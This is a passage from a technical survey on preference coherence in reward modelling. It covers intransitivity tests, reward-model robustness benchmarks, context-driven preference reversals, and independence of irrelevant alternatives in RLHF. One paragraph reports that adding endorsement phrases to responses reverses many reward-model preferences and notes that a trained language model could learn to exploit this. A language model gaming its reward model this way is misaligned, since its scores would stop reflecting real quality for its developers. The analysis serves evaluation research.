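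Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to such choices. Each compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. He counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time, and some participants' preferences formed cycles by this measure.

Regenwetter and colleagues object that a majority taken over time can be cyclic even if the person is consistent at every moment. They describe a professor who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and her rankings of the places by distance match those of Condorcet's three voters, so her choices over a term form the same majority cycle.

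Their own test asks whether any fixed mix of consistent orderings could produce the observed rates. For every triple, such a mix must satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} - p_{AC} \leq 1.$$

This is the earlier limit on hidden contexts, under which the three winning shares in a cycle add up to at most 2. With up to five options, these inequalities are also sufficient. The professor passes. Suppose a colleague chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The colleague's majorities contain no cycle, but the colleague still fails because the left side is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1.

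Six of Tversky's eight participants had rates outside these limits, but only one by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices across people. Twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. One student violated the limits significantly, in two of the three sets.

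Their data also show that a count of cycles can be misleading. That student's choices in one of those sets contained 29 cycles among 200 triples. Another student's choices contained 49, about as many as coin flips would produce, yet they fitted a mix of consistent orderings perfectly.

But passing this test is weak evidence of consistency. A person who followed a cycle half the time and its reverse the other half would choose each option in a pair equally often, and so would pass. In simulations the test detected 77% of violations drawn at random, but that rate may not hold for the small, specific violations that Tversky predicted. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a published comment on this work, focuses on the assumption that people draw a new preference at random for each choice. If people instead keep one ordering for a whole session and make errors,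 pooling their choices by pair discards the most useful information, namely which answers they gave in the same session.

Other researchers still defend Tversky. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of his task and found that many individuals' majority choices formed cycles of the kind that a model based on his theory predicts. A mix of consistent orderings could also produce these cycles, but it gives no reason to expect them in the predicted direction. It is therefore still unknown how often preferences are truly cyclic. These studies also used choices between gambles, which may be a poor guide to how people compare written responses.

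### Comparisons that would decide the matter

For human annotators, the most informative experiment would have each person compare all ten pairs among five responses, at least twice in a session and over many sessions. Other tasks would separate the repeats so that people don't just remember their answers. The experiment would need to record who answered, when, and in what order the responses appeared. Annotators should also be able to call a tie, because people who are forced to choose when they have no preference pick at random.

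Repeats within a session give an estimate of the error rate, which most existing datasets lack. Suppose an annotator errs independently on 10% of comparisons. If they have a consistent ranking, a given triple forms a cycle in a single pass about 9% of the time, but the same cycle appears in both passes less than 1% of the time. If their preference is truly cyclic, that cycle appears in both passes 53% of the time.

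| Cause | What repeated comparisons should show |
|---|---|
| One ordering with random error | Answers change mainly for close pairs, and cycles rarely repeat |
| Several consistent orderings | Answers from one session fit a ranking better than answers pooled across sessions |
| Cyclic preferences | The same cycle repeats within a session, for more than a few people |

A trained pairwise preference model needs a different experiment, since a fixed network gives the same output every time it sees the same input. A developer could train the model several times on different samples of the same labels. Cycles that appear in only one run are probably fitting errors. If a cycle appears in every run, annotators could repeat its three comparisons to show whether it comes from their preferences or from a bias that all the runs share.

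A language model used as a judge can give different answers to the same question, and developers can collect thousands of repeats cheaply. Labelling the options with new random letters on each call would remove the doubt about labels. Stating one criterion in the prompt would then test whether changing criteria cause the cycles. Zhang and colleagues' judge still produced some cycles on single checklist items, and repeated calls on those triples would show how many of the cycles are noise.

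## Does the ordering respond to added context as it should?

Since a reward model can't produce a cycle on one prompt, a developer looking for incoherence can change the prompt or the wording of the responses and see whether the order changes. A typo shouldn't change the order, but a different question may require the opposite order. People disagree about how some changes, such as telling a language model where it is deployed, should affect the order.

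Most published tests apply only one of these standards, and the same behavior can make a reward model pass one kind of test and fail the other. For example, a model that ignored the prompt would keep the same ranking when someone reworded the prompt, but it would also rank answers in the same order for a doctor and a worried parent.

### Edits that should not matter

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have one better and one worse response. The edits should keep the better response ahead. Some put the text into a fixed template, for instance by adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, such as typos, speech-recognition errors and a language model's paraphrases. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. They tested seven reward models and three language models that compare two responses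 directly, all of which ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024.

The table gives the percentage of pairs that five of these models ranked correctly before and after an edit. The last model is a pairwise judge.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama 8B (v0.2) | URM-LLaMa 8B | QRM-Llama 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91 → 92 | 87 → 86 | 71 → 74 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
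| Empty phrases such as "and true is true" | 92 → 85 | 88 → 82 | 71 → 83 | 89 → 87 | 93 → 92 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 85 → 73 | 75 → 65 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 84 → 60 | 75 → 55 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Text in the prompt that the user says to ignore | 91 → 82 | 87 → 44 | 71 → 68 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 98 → 91 | 55 → 53 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
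| Comments marking good code "bad" and bad code "good" | 93 → 22 | 86 → 15 | 70 → 18 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The look-alike characters are the clearest case, because a human reader can't see the difference. The networks receive different character codes, so they may be failing to read the text rather than changing what they prefer. The swapped formats are closer to a false preference. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the first model lost 22 points, so it must have been rewarding the box as well as the mathematics.

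The standard for the last row is debatable. The comments don't affect what the code does, and Wu and colleagues count any reversal as an error. But a user might reasonably dislike a correct program with the comment "bad" on every line. When Wu and colleagues added "bad" to both programs, most models' accuracy hardly changed.

Some accuracy scores fell far below the 50% that guessing would give. The reward model GRM-Llama3-8B dropped from 92% to 19% when the prompt was written in a cipher that shifts each letter by two places. Failing to decode the prompt would explain a drop to about 50%, but not a preference for the worse response in about four out of five pairs. The judge Self-taught-evaluator fell from 91% to 8% on safety pairs when the prompt was edited to ask for a story about an amoral chatbot, though the same edit raised the accuracy of Skywork's 8B judge.

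Leaderboard positions changed too. After 18 of the 28 edits, the reward model with the highest original accuracy no longer led the other six.

### What accuracy hides

These figures are net changes. If $b$ is the share of pairs that a model ranks correctly before an edit but wrongly after it, and $c$ is the share that changes the other way, accuracy moves from $a$ to

$$a' = a - b + c.$$

The share of pairs that reversed is $b + c$, which the two accuracies don't determine. They only limit it:

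$$|a - a'| \;\leq\; b + c \;\leq\; \min(a + a',\; 2 - a - a').$$

The lower limit applies when all the reversals go one way, and the upper limit when as many as possible cancel out. For the first model in the table, paraphrasing reversed between 16% and 34% of pairs. For QRM-Llama, quotation marks raised accuracy by only about three points but may have reversed as many as 55% of pairs.

Here are two invented reward models, each tested on 100 pairs:

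| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before and after | 78 | 63 |
| Correct, then wrong | 2 | 17 |
| Wrong, then correct | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong before and after | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy before → after | 80% → 78% | 80% → 78% |
| Pairs reversed | 2 | 32 |

Reporting only average accuracy would make the two models look identical. The 15 reversals that corrected an error should not count in Model 2's favor, because they resulted from an edit that carries no information about quality. Another such edit could undo them.

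Counting reversals also requires no labels. If an edit should not change the order, a model that reverses a pair must have ranked it wrongly either before or after the edit. Its average error rate over the two versions is therefore at least half its reversal rate. For Model 2, this lower bound is 16%, and the actual average error rate is 21%.

### Training on paraphrases

To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues trained it to score a response and its paraphrase alike. Their training data gave each response $y$ a numerical rating $s$, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$. The reward model $r$ then minimised the average of

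$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

with $\alpha = 10$. The second term alone would be useless, because a model that gave every response the same score would satisfy it perfectly. The first term forces the scores to track quality.

| RewardBench category | Standard, original text | Standard, edited text | With paraphrase term, original text | With paraphrase term, edited text |
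|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The drop in Chat Hard accuracy roughly halved, from 16.6 points to 8.7, which Wu and colleagues emphasise, but more than half of that improvement comes from the new model being less accurate on the original text. Accuracy on edited text is the better measure, and it rose by three to four points in three categories and fell by two in Safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety fell because the training data contained no explicit safety examples.

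The benefit extended to edits unlike the paraphrases used in training. In Chat Hard, oddly, it appeared only on those other edits, where the average drop fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. The drop from paraphrases hardly changed (6.6 points before and 6.4 after). Adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples, without the second term, helped less in every category.

They then used both reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. A language-model judge preferred the new model's picks in up to 59% of cases. When the two picks were almost equally long, the new model's win rates were 58% and 57% on two sets of prompts. A language model fine-tuned on such picks won only 52% of length-matched comparisons, and samples of 100 to 250 are too small to distinguish that from an even split. The judge model also generated the training paraphrases, so human readers might not see the same gain.

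Pulling the scores of similar texts together could also hide small differences that matter, such as a single wrong digit. These experiments don't measure that effect, but the lower accuracy on original text is consistent with it.

### A statistical test for lost confidence

An edit can weaken a correct preference without reversing it. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, test for this with the Bradley-Terry probability that a reward model gives to the better response, which they call its confidence. The test has four steps:

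1. Compute the confidence for each pair before and after an edit, and subtract the second from the first. Call the difference $\Delta_i$.
2. Divide the average difference by its standard deviation to get an effect size, and multiply by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of pairs, to get a test statistic.
3. Flip the sign of each $\Delta_i$ at random, and recompute the statistic. Repeat this $B$ times. If the edit had no systematic effect, a loss of a given size would be as likely as a gain, so the flipped data show what chance produces.
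4. If $c$ of the $B$ random versions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

Comparing each pair with itself removes the variation between easy and hard pairs, which makes small systematic losses easier to detect. Ten tests at the 5% level would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if they were independent, so Zang and colleagues also correct for multiple tests.

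They tested 26 models on chat prompts from RM-Bench. Five edits changed the prompt and five changed the responses.

| Edit to the prompt | Models with a significant loss | Edit to the responses | Models with a significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added emphasis, such as quotation marks | 2 | Longer, more detailed version | 4 |
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 3 | Structured Markdown version | 9 |
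| Typos | 11 | Translation plus structure | 11 |
| Irrelevant username | 12 | Synonyms | 20 |
| Irrelevant web link | 13 | Translation | 22 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models failed on both kinds of edit, but in their own results 15 did, and seven more failed only on edited responses. The newest generation of Skywork models, trained on the cleaned comparisons of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also lost confidence after some edits. The 8B Llama version did so after six of the ten, including an added username, and the 8B Qwen version only after the synonym and translation edits. Losses were small in mathematics and code, and larger in chat and safety.

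The largest failures are also the hardest to interpret. The response edits are supposed to preserve meaning, but Zang and colleagues describe synonyms and translation as altering a response's "semantic core". If a translation blurred the error that made one response worse, a reward model should become less confident in its preference for the other.

A pass doesn't mean much either. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was one of four models with no significant loss in the audit, but on RewardBench it lost 15 points of accuracy to paraphrases and up to 19 to typos. Several of its effect sizes in the audit were between 0.17 and 0.19, while a loss of 0.11 counted as significant for another model. This is probably because the correction sets a separate threshold for each test, and it makes counts of failures a poor way to compare models.

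**The test measures whether average confidence falls, not how many preferences reverse.** An edit that lowers confidence from about 0.9 to about 0.6 on every pair produces a highly significant loss without changing any order. If confidence instead falls from 0.6 to 0.4 on half of the pairs and rises from 0.4 to 0.6 on the rest, every pair reverses but the average loss is zero. The test is also one-sided, so a gain always counts as a pass. For the Llama-based Skywork model, structured Markdown raised confidence with an effect size of 0.49, while translation lowered it by 0.55. When one edit combined Markdown and translation, the loss was only 0.17.

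The measure seems to predict how these edits affect later training. Zang and colleagues took five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. With each one, they trained one language model on clean prompts and another on prompts and responses with these edits. GPT-5 then compared the two. The riskier the reward model, the more often the language model trained on edited text lost, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Models chosen from the two ends of the range tend to show a stronger correlation than randomly chosen ones, so the figure is better evidence of the correlation's direction than of its strength.

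### Paraphrases found by searching

Training moves a language model toward whatever its reward model scores highly, rather than toward random edits, so a developer may also want to know whether a harmful rewording exists at all. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for one. It starts with a pair of responses that the reward model ranks correctly and finds the five words or word pieces in each response that most affect the gap between the scores. GPT-4o then rewrites the text at those places, with instructions to keep the meaning. The search repeats this up to 15 times and stops as soon as the order reverses.

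| Reward model | Harmlessness pairs: correct at first | Of these, reversed | TruthfulQA pairs: correct at first | Of these, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 28.4% | 63.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 28.4% | 64.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 14.4% | 60.0% |

The harmlessness pairs come from HH-RLHF. The TruthfulQA pairs set a true answer against a false one that a language model had produced.

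These rates measure how often a search finds a reversal, not how often ordinary paraphrases cause one. Even if each of 15 independent attempts had only a 3.5% chance of reversing a pair, 41% of pairs would reverse at some point. The real attempts build on each other and target the most sensitive words, so this calculation doesn't estimate the rate for ordinary paraphrases, but it shows that the rate could be far below 41%. The meaning may also drift over 15 rounds of rewriting.

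The search covers only pairs that the model first ranked correctly, so it can find only reversals from right to wrong. On TruthfulQA, the two Skywork models ranked fewer than 30% of pairs correctly, and a model that mostly prefers the false answer may have ranked those few pairs correctly by only narrow margins. A high reversal rate among them is weak evidence of how stable the model's other rankings are.

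The researchers also tested phrases that judge the response. They added a warning such as "this response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. Trying up to five such combinations reversed 36% of the larger Skywork model's correct harmlessness preferences and 85% of its correct TruthfulQA preferences. A language model could learn to add the endorsement during training, so this weakness may be easier to exploit than sensitivity to particular synonyms.

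The researchers could often detect the altered pairs from the network's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses that state as many features, only a few of which are active at once. On harmlessness pairs, a classifier using these features identified the larger Skywork model's reversed paraphrases with 95% accuracy, compared with 51% from the raw internal state. The rankings were harder to repair. A learned correction restored 81% of the preferences reversed by added phrases but only 21% of those reversed by paraphrases, and it broke 6% of the preferences on unedited text.

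### When another question should reverse the order

The opposite test changes the meaning and checks whether the order follows. An early version comes from Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, pairs two similar instructions that need different answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. Let $y_A$ be the right response to instruction $x_A$ and $y_B$ the right response to $x_B$. The benchmark measures two things:

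- Response consistency is the share of cases in which $r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)$, so the instruction stays the same and the response changes.
- Instruction consistency is the share in which $r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$, so the response stays the same and the instruction changes.

Researchers trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on four tasks: question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The models averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, although they ranked 75.6% of ordinary test pairs correctly. Three of the researchers, deciding by majority vote on 100 examples, scored 82.8% on response consistency and 81.7% on instruction consistency.

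A model that ignores the instruction gives each response one fixed score, so it ranks $y_A$ and $y_B$ in the same order under both instructions and is right exactly once. It therefore scores 50%. If we test both instructions of every pair, and the model gets both right in a share $u$ of cases and both wrong in a share $w$, its accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac{u - w}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 53.6% would mean that correct reversals outnumber backward ones by about 7% of the pairs. That accuracy could come from a model that almost never responds to the instruction, or from one that responds often but in the wrong direction nearly half the time.

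The second measure has a flaw that comes from the Bradley-Terry model. The training comparisons are always between two responses to one prompt, so each prompt's scores can shift by a different constant without changing any predicted probability. A reward model that ranks every response perfectly could thus fail instruction consistency on any number of examples. Shen and colleagues did expect lower scores on this measure, because reward models learn to rank responses and not instructions. We can remove the constants by comparing the gaps:

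$$D = \big[r(x_A,y_A) - r(x_A,y_B)\big] - \big[r(x_B,y_A) - r(x_B,y_B)\big].$$

$D$ is positive if changing the instruction moves the scores in the right direction, even if it doesn't move them far enough to reverse the order. Suppose $y_A$ leads by 3 under its own instruction and by 1 under the other. Then $D = 2$, so the model responded to the change but gave it too little weight. A $D$ near zero means that the change had almost no effect on the gap between the scores, and a negative $D$ means that it moved the scores in the wrong direction. These failures need different fixes, but the two published scores don't distinguish them.

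To see how consistency affects RLHF, Shen and colleagues trained two chatbots on questions from Stack Exchange, one with an ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model fine-tuned on examples in the benchmark's format. Human raters compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the second chatbot's in 42% of cases and the first's in 31%. They rated the second chatbot's answers as more useful, but no more relevant and hardly more factual. The fine-tuning may have improved the reward model in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency. The methods the team designed without the benchmark's format in mind raised response consistency only to 57.3%.

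The reward models are small and several generations old, so their scores shouldn't be taken as typical of current models. But *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) later found a related problem. Removing the question barely changed how reward models ranked answers. The ranking should stay the same if the worse answer has an error that is visible without the question, such as a slip in a calculation. But it should depend on the question when the worse answer is a flawless response to a different one, and these are the cases Contrast Instructions covers.

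### Contexts written to reverse a preference

Pitis and colleagues keep the prompt and both responses fixed and change only an added context. Their datasets contain more than 20,000 examples in matched pairs, and the two contexts in each pair favor different responses. For example, one prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The criterion in one context is whether the essay uses verified facts about nutrition and history, and in the other it is whether the essay considers the effect on the food industry.

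Because the pairs are balanced, a model that ignores the context scores 50% here too. In the only earlier dataset of this kind, the response that was better with the context was usually also better without it, so a model could do well by ignoring the context.

Existing models did better with the context than without it, but sometimes failed to use it fully. Pitis and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on their data. It predicted preferences in context better than Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo on these datasets, on another team's dataset, and on versions of RewardBench and Chatbot Arena with added context. The result on the other team's data is the most useful, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training examples and a model trained on them could have learned GPT-4 Turbo's habits. Models predicted preferences best from a specific criterion, less well from a description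 of a situation, and least well from a single user profile used for every prompt.

A criterion often names the feature on which the responses differ, whereas a real user is more likely to mention, for example, that they are a nurse without saying what kind of response they want. Also, every context in the data determines which response is preferred, so training on it doesn't teach a model to ignore irrelevant context. A developer who fine-tunes on such pairs should therefore repeat the first kind of test afterwards, with added sentences that shouldn't matter.

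### Deployment contexts

Some context is neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested whether language models keep the same values in different deployments, using more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five deployment contexts. One of its measures is the exchange rate, which is how much of one good a model treats as equal in value to a unit of another. These rates changed by a median factor of 2.47 between contexts. After a change of that size, a model that had treated 10 units of one good as worth one unit of another might require about 25 units, or only about 4.

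The study examined choices made by language models, not by trained reward models, so its results apply most directly to language models used as judges. With so many choices, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant, so the size of the shifts is more informative than the number of significant ones.

Whether the shifts are errors depends on which judgments we consider basic in Sen's sense, meaning that they are meant to hold in all circumstances. If the relative value of two lives is basic, no job description should change it. But an emergency line could reasonably weigh speed against thoroughness differently from a research library. A single average over all kinds of goods can't settle this, because it may combine desirable shifts with alarming ones.

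Two checks are possible even when people disagree about the right order. The first is to describe the same deployment in different words. If "you work for a hospital" and "your employer is a hospital" give different exchange rates, that part of the shift is due to wording, which isn't justified under any view of the right order. The second is the sure-thing test described earlier. If all the contexts give the same ranking, the ranking without a context should match it.

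### Recording reversals pair by pair

A developer could combine these tests in one protocol:

1. Choose the pairs of responses and write three versions of each prompt. One adds a fact that should reverse the order, one adds an irrelevant fact of similar length, and one rewords the prompt without adding anything.
2. Have people confirm what each version should do before anyone sees the scores. Put the cases they can't agree on in a separate group, and don't count these as right or wrong.
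3. Fix the number of edits in advance and report the result of every one. If a search chose the edits, report how many it tried.
4. Record the gap between the two scores before and after each edit. With a language-model judge, average over both orders of the responses and several calls, so that position bias and random variation don't pass for an effect of context.
5. Publish the four counts from the table of two invented models for each kind of edit, and list the pairs that reversed.

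The irrelevant facts serve as a control. Suppose adding "the user is a doctor" reverses 40% of the pairs it should reverse, and adding "the user's favourite colour is green" reverses 35% of the same pairs. Then most of the apparent sensitivity to the user's profession may be a reaction to any added sentence. If the irrelevant fact reversed only 2% of the pairs, the 40% would be good evidence that the model uses the user's profession, though it would still miss 60% of the reversals it should make.

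A reversal matters more when the score gaps are larger. If a Bradley-Terry gap moves from 0.1 to −0.1, the predicted chance that the first response wins falls from 52% to 48%, and training on either score would have nearly the same effect. If the gap moves from 2 to −2, the chance falls from 88% to 12%. Each counts as one reversal, so a developer needs the distribution of gaps as well as the number of reversals.

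A test should measure separately whether reversals favor a direction and how often they occur. To check for a direction, one can compare the number of pairs that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. For the second invented model, those numbers are 17 and 15, which gives no sign of a direction. But the same model fails badly on how often the order changes, at 32%. If a test finds no reversals in 200 independent pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, and a language model trained against the scores may encounter far more than 200 pairs.

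## May a new alternative change the order of the old ones?

Adding a new response to a reward model's comparisons and refitting the model can change the order of the old responses. Economists and voting theorists have each proposed a condition that limits such changes. The two conditions differ, but both are called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Reward learning can therefore assume independence in one sense, as Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) say in *RLHF and IIA*, and violate it in the other, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues say.

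### Luce's condition and Arrow's condition

The condition that Xu and colleagues discuss comes from R. Duncan Luce and concerns choices from a menu. Let $P(x \mid S)$ be the chance that a person picks $x$ from the menu $S$. For any two menus $S$ and $T$ that both contain $x$ and $y$, Luce requires

$$\frac{P(x \mid S)}{P(y \mid S)} = \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(y \mid T)}.$$

The usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to menus of more than two options makes the chance of picking $x$ proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The ratio of the chance of picking $x$ to the chance of picking $y$ is then $e^{r(x)-r(y)}$ on every menu that contains both, so any fixed set of scores satisfies Luce's condition.

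Arrow's condition instead concerns the rule that turns votes into a ranking. It requires the collective order of two alternatives to depend only on how the sources rank those two. To check whether a method satisfies it, one has to fit the scores with and without the other alternatives and compare the results.

### Five voters and a third response

Suppose three annotators rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If the data contain only A and B, A wins by 3 to 2 and gets the higher score. If the data also include C, and every pair is compared equally often, A beats C by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 5 to 0, so B has 7 wins in total, A has 6 and C has 2. The fit follows the Borda order and puts B first. The scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, which gives A a 42% chance of beating B, although A won 60% of their comparisons.

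This breaks Arrow's condition, because nobody changed their order of A and B. Each fit still satisfies Luce's condition by itself. The annotators' first choices also satisfy it for this pair, since they favor A by 3 to 2 whether or not C is an option.

The reversal also depends on how the developer samples pairs. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either of them with C, and the vote shares stay the same, A remains ahead.

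Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this example with the colour-naming set-up they used for Condorcet's cycle, with blue as A, red as B and green as C. They again trained one copy of a language model by RLHF and another by self-play, which approximates a maximal lottery. When the data included only red and blue, both copies named blue almost every time. When green was added, the RLHF copy named red almost every time, while the self-play copy still named blue.

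The experiment confirms what each method optimizes for, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform on real text. It used one prompt for each set of colours, and the self-play copy read the share of votes for each pair from a table. A practical version would have to learn those shares with a pairwise preference model, which could make errors.

One example can show that a rule breaks Arrow's condition, but not how often it does. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, propose a score for this. They remove each alternative in turn, apply the rule again and count how many of the remaining pairs change order. The score is 1 if no pair ever changes order and 0 if every remaining pair does each time. For the five voters, the Borda count scores 2/3, because removing C reverses the order of A and B, but removing A or B doesn't change the order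 of the remaining pair.

Of five voting rules applied to the ballots of 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count had the highest score most often. In one ward with five candidates, it scored 0.93, which means 2 reversals out of a possible 30, while the single transferable vote, the rule Scotland uses, scored 0.73. These results suggest that a Borda order is fairly stable in practice, at least when many voters rank a few candidates. The comparison omitted rules that follow pairwise majorities, which would score a perfect 1 on any election without ties or a majority cycle.

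### What a maximal lottery keeps fixed

Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude from the colour experiment that methods based on maximal lotteries satisfy independence. That holds for the case they tested, where the lottery gave green no probability. People would not, on balance, prefer any alternative to a draw from a maximal lottery, so removing an alternative that the lottery never picks leaves it maximal. Similarly, if the lottery is unique, a new response changes it only if people would, on balance, prefer that response to a draw from the old lottery.

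Removing a member of a cycle, however, can change how likely the remaining responses are relative to each other. In the earlier example of five annotators with cyclic majorities, the lottery was 20% A, 60% B and 20% C. Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2, so the new lottery always picks A. B goes from the most likely response to one that the language model never gives, although no annotator has changed their order of A and B. With Condorcet's three voters, removing any one response changes the probabilities of the other two from a third each to 100% and 0%.

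The claim is based on Brandl and Brandt's theorem about comparisons between lotteries. If $M$ is the matrix of vote margins, people prefer lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ on balance when $p^\top M q > 0$, and this number depends only on the margins between alternatives that $p$ or $q$ might pick. C therefore doesn't affect the comparison of A with B. But finding the best lottery on the whole menu also uses the other margins, so the probabilities a language model learns do depend on C.

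Any rule that follows the majority when only two responses are available will, in some cases, change their order when a third is added. In a three-way cycle, each response beats one of the others and loses to the other, so whichever response the rule picks from all three will lose to the one that beats it once the third is removed.

### Dogs, cats and felines

Xu and colleagues object to Luce's condition because people's choices between texts don't satisfy it. Suppose half of a population likes dogs and half likes cats, and each person chooses between guesses at their favourite pet: "dog", "cat" and "feline". When only "dog" and "cat" are available, each gets half of the choices. When "feline" is added, dog lovers still pick "dog", while cat lovers split evenly between the two synonyms. The shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the ratio of "dog" to "cat" rises from 1 to 2. A model that scores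 all three equally would predict a third for each, which would mean that adding a synonym for "cat" made some people stop choosing "dog".

The pet lovers in this example are consistent. They satisfy a condition weaker than Luce's, defined in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026): ranking only the items on a menu gives the same results as ranking everything and then deleting the items that are not on the menu. A failure of Luce's condition is therefore no sign that anyone's preferences are incoherent, since mixing two groups with stable tastes is enough to cause it.

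Whether it harms a reward model depends on how the data is collected. If annotators see two messages at a time, they split evenly on every pair, and the fitted model correctly gives all three messages equal scores. If they choose one of three, the model fits the shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 by scoring "dog" 0.69 above "cat", and so predicts that "dog" would beat "cat" in 67% of direct comparisons.

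The error can rank the less popular kind of response first. In another example by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people like one kind of response, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. When people choose among two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the popular ones get 30% each and the other gets 40%, so the less popular response gets the highest score.

More generally, if each kind has a single score, the fit gives the higher score to whichever kind people pick more often than they would at random. Suppose a language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, and annotators choose among four of its responses. In menus that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up about 66% of the responses but gets only 60% of the choices, so it ends up with the lower score. The problem is therefore worse when the language model already writes mostly what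 people want. In mixed menus of two, each kind makes up half of the responses, so the kind that most people prefer gets the higher score.

This affects reward learning followed by reinforcement learning, and also direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the choices without a separate reward model. Both avoid it with two responses per menu but can fail with three or more. Inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning uses the logarithm of a response's probability as its reward, to reflect the diversity of preferences. If 60% prefer the popular idea, each wording of it becomes 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other idea. With 10 wordings of each, the popular idea appears 60% of the time, as intended. With 10 wordings of the popular idea and 100 of the other, it appears only 13% of the time, because the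 total probabilities of the two ideas are in the ratio 15 to 100. Sequence likelihood calibration, which trains a language model to give preferred responses higher probability than rejected ones, fails the same way. Xu and colleagues infer that both methods would favor ideas that take longer to express, since longer texts have more equivalent wordings, but they did not test this on real models.

The study tested reward learning with answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that led it to choose an informative answer about 70% of the time, however many answers it saw. A reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of new choices correctly. A second model, trained on menus with one short answer and three informative ones, was right less than 50%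 of the time and tended to score the short answers higher. As in the pet example, splitting 70% among three informative answers gives each about 23%, less than the short answer's 30%. The study used one prompt and simulated annotators, but the effect follows from the form of the data and doesn't depend on the topic.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting each choice into several pairwise comparisons, but caution that this may have its own flaws. The obvious conversion, which records the chosen answer as beating each rejected one, doesn't help here. In 100 menus, the 30 choices of the short answer count as 90 wins over informative answers, while the 70 choices of an informative answer count as only 70 wins over the short one, so the short answer still wins 56% of these comparisons. Asking annotators to rank all four answers and then using every pair would fix this, because the short answer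 would lose 70% of its comparisons with each informative one.

### Near-copies in pairwise data

Pairwise comparisons remove the problem with menus, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to them can still change when near-copies are added to the data. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) introduced the requirement for approximate clones described earlier, adapting it from a condition in voting theory. They represent each response as a list of numbers, such as a text embedding, and call two responses approximate clones if their lists are close together. The requirement applies only when the observed win rate for each pair matches the true rate in the population.

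Standard fitting can change the order of the old responses even when the new one is an exact copy of one of them. The proof uses a population of annotators who rank three responses with some random error. 40% of them rank the responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the remaining 30% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 64% of the time, B beats C 64% of the time, and C beats A 55% of the time. The table shows each response's average share of wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

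| Response | Three responses | With a copy of C | With a copy of C, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53% | 51% | 53% |
| B | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| C | 47% | 48% | 47% |

With the copy added, B has a second opponent that it usually beats, and A has a second opponent that it usually loses to. B therefore moves into first place, although the copy adds no information about people's preferences.

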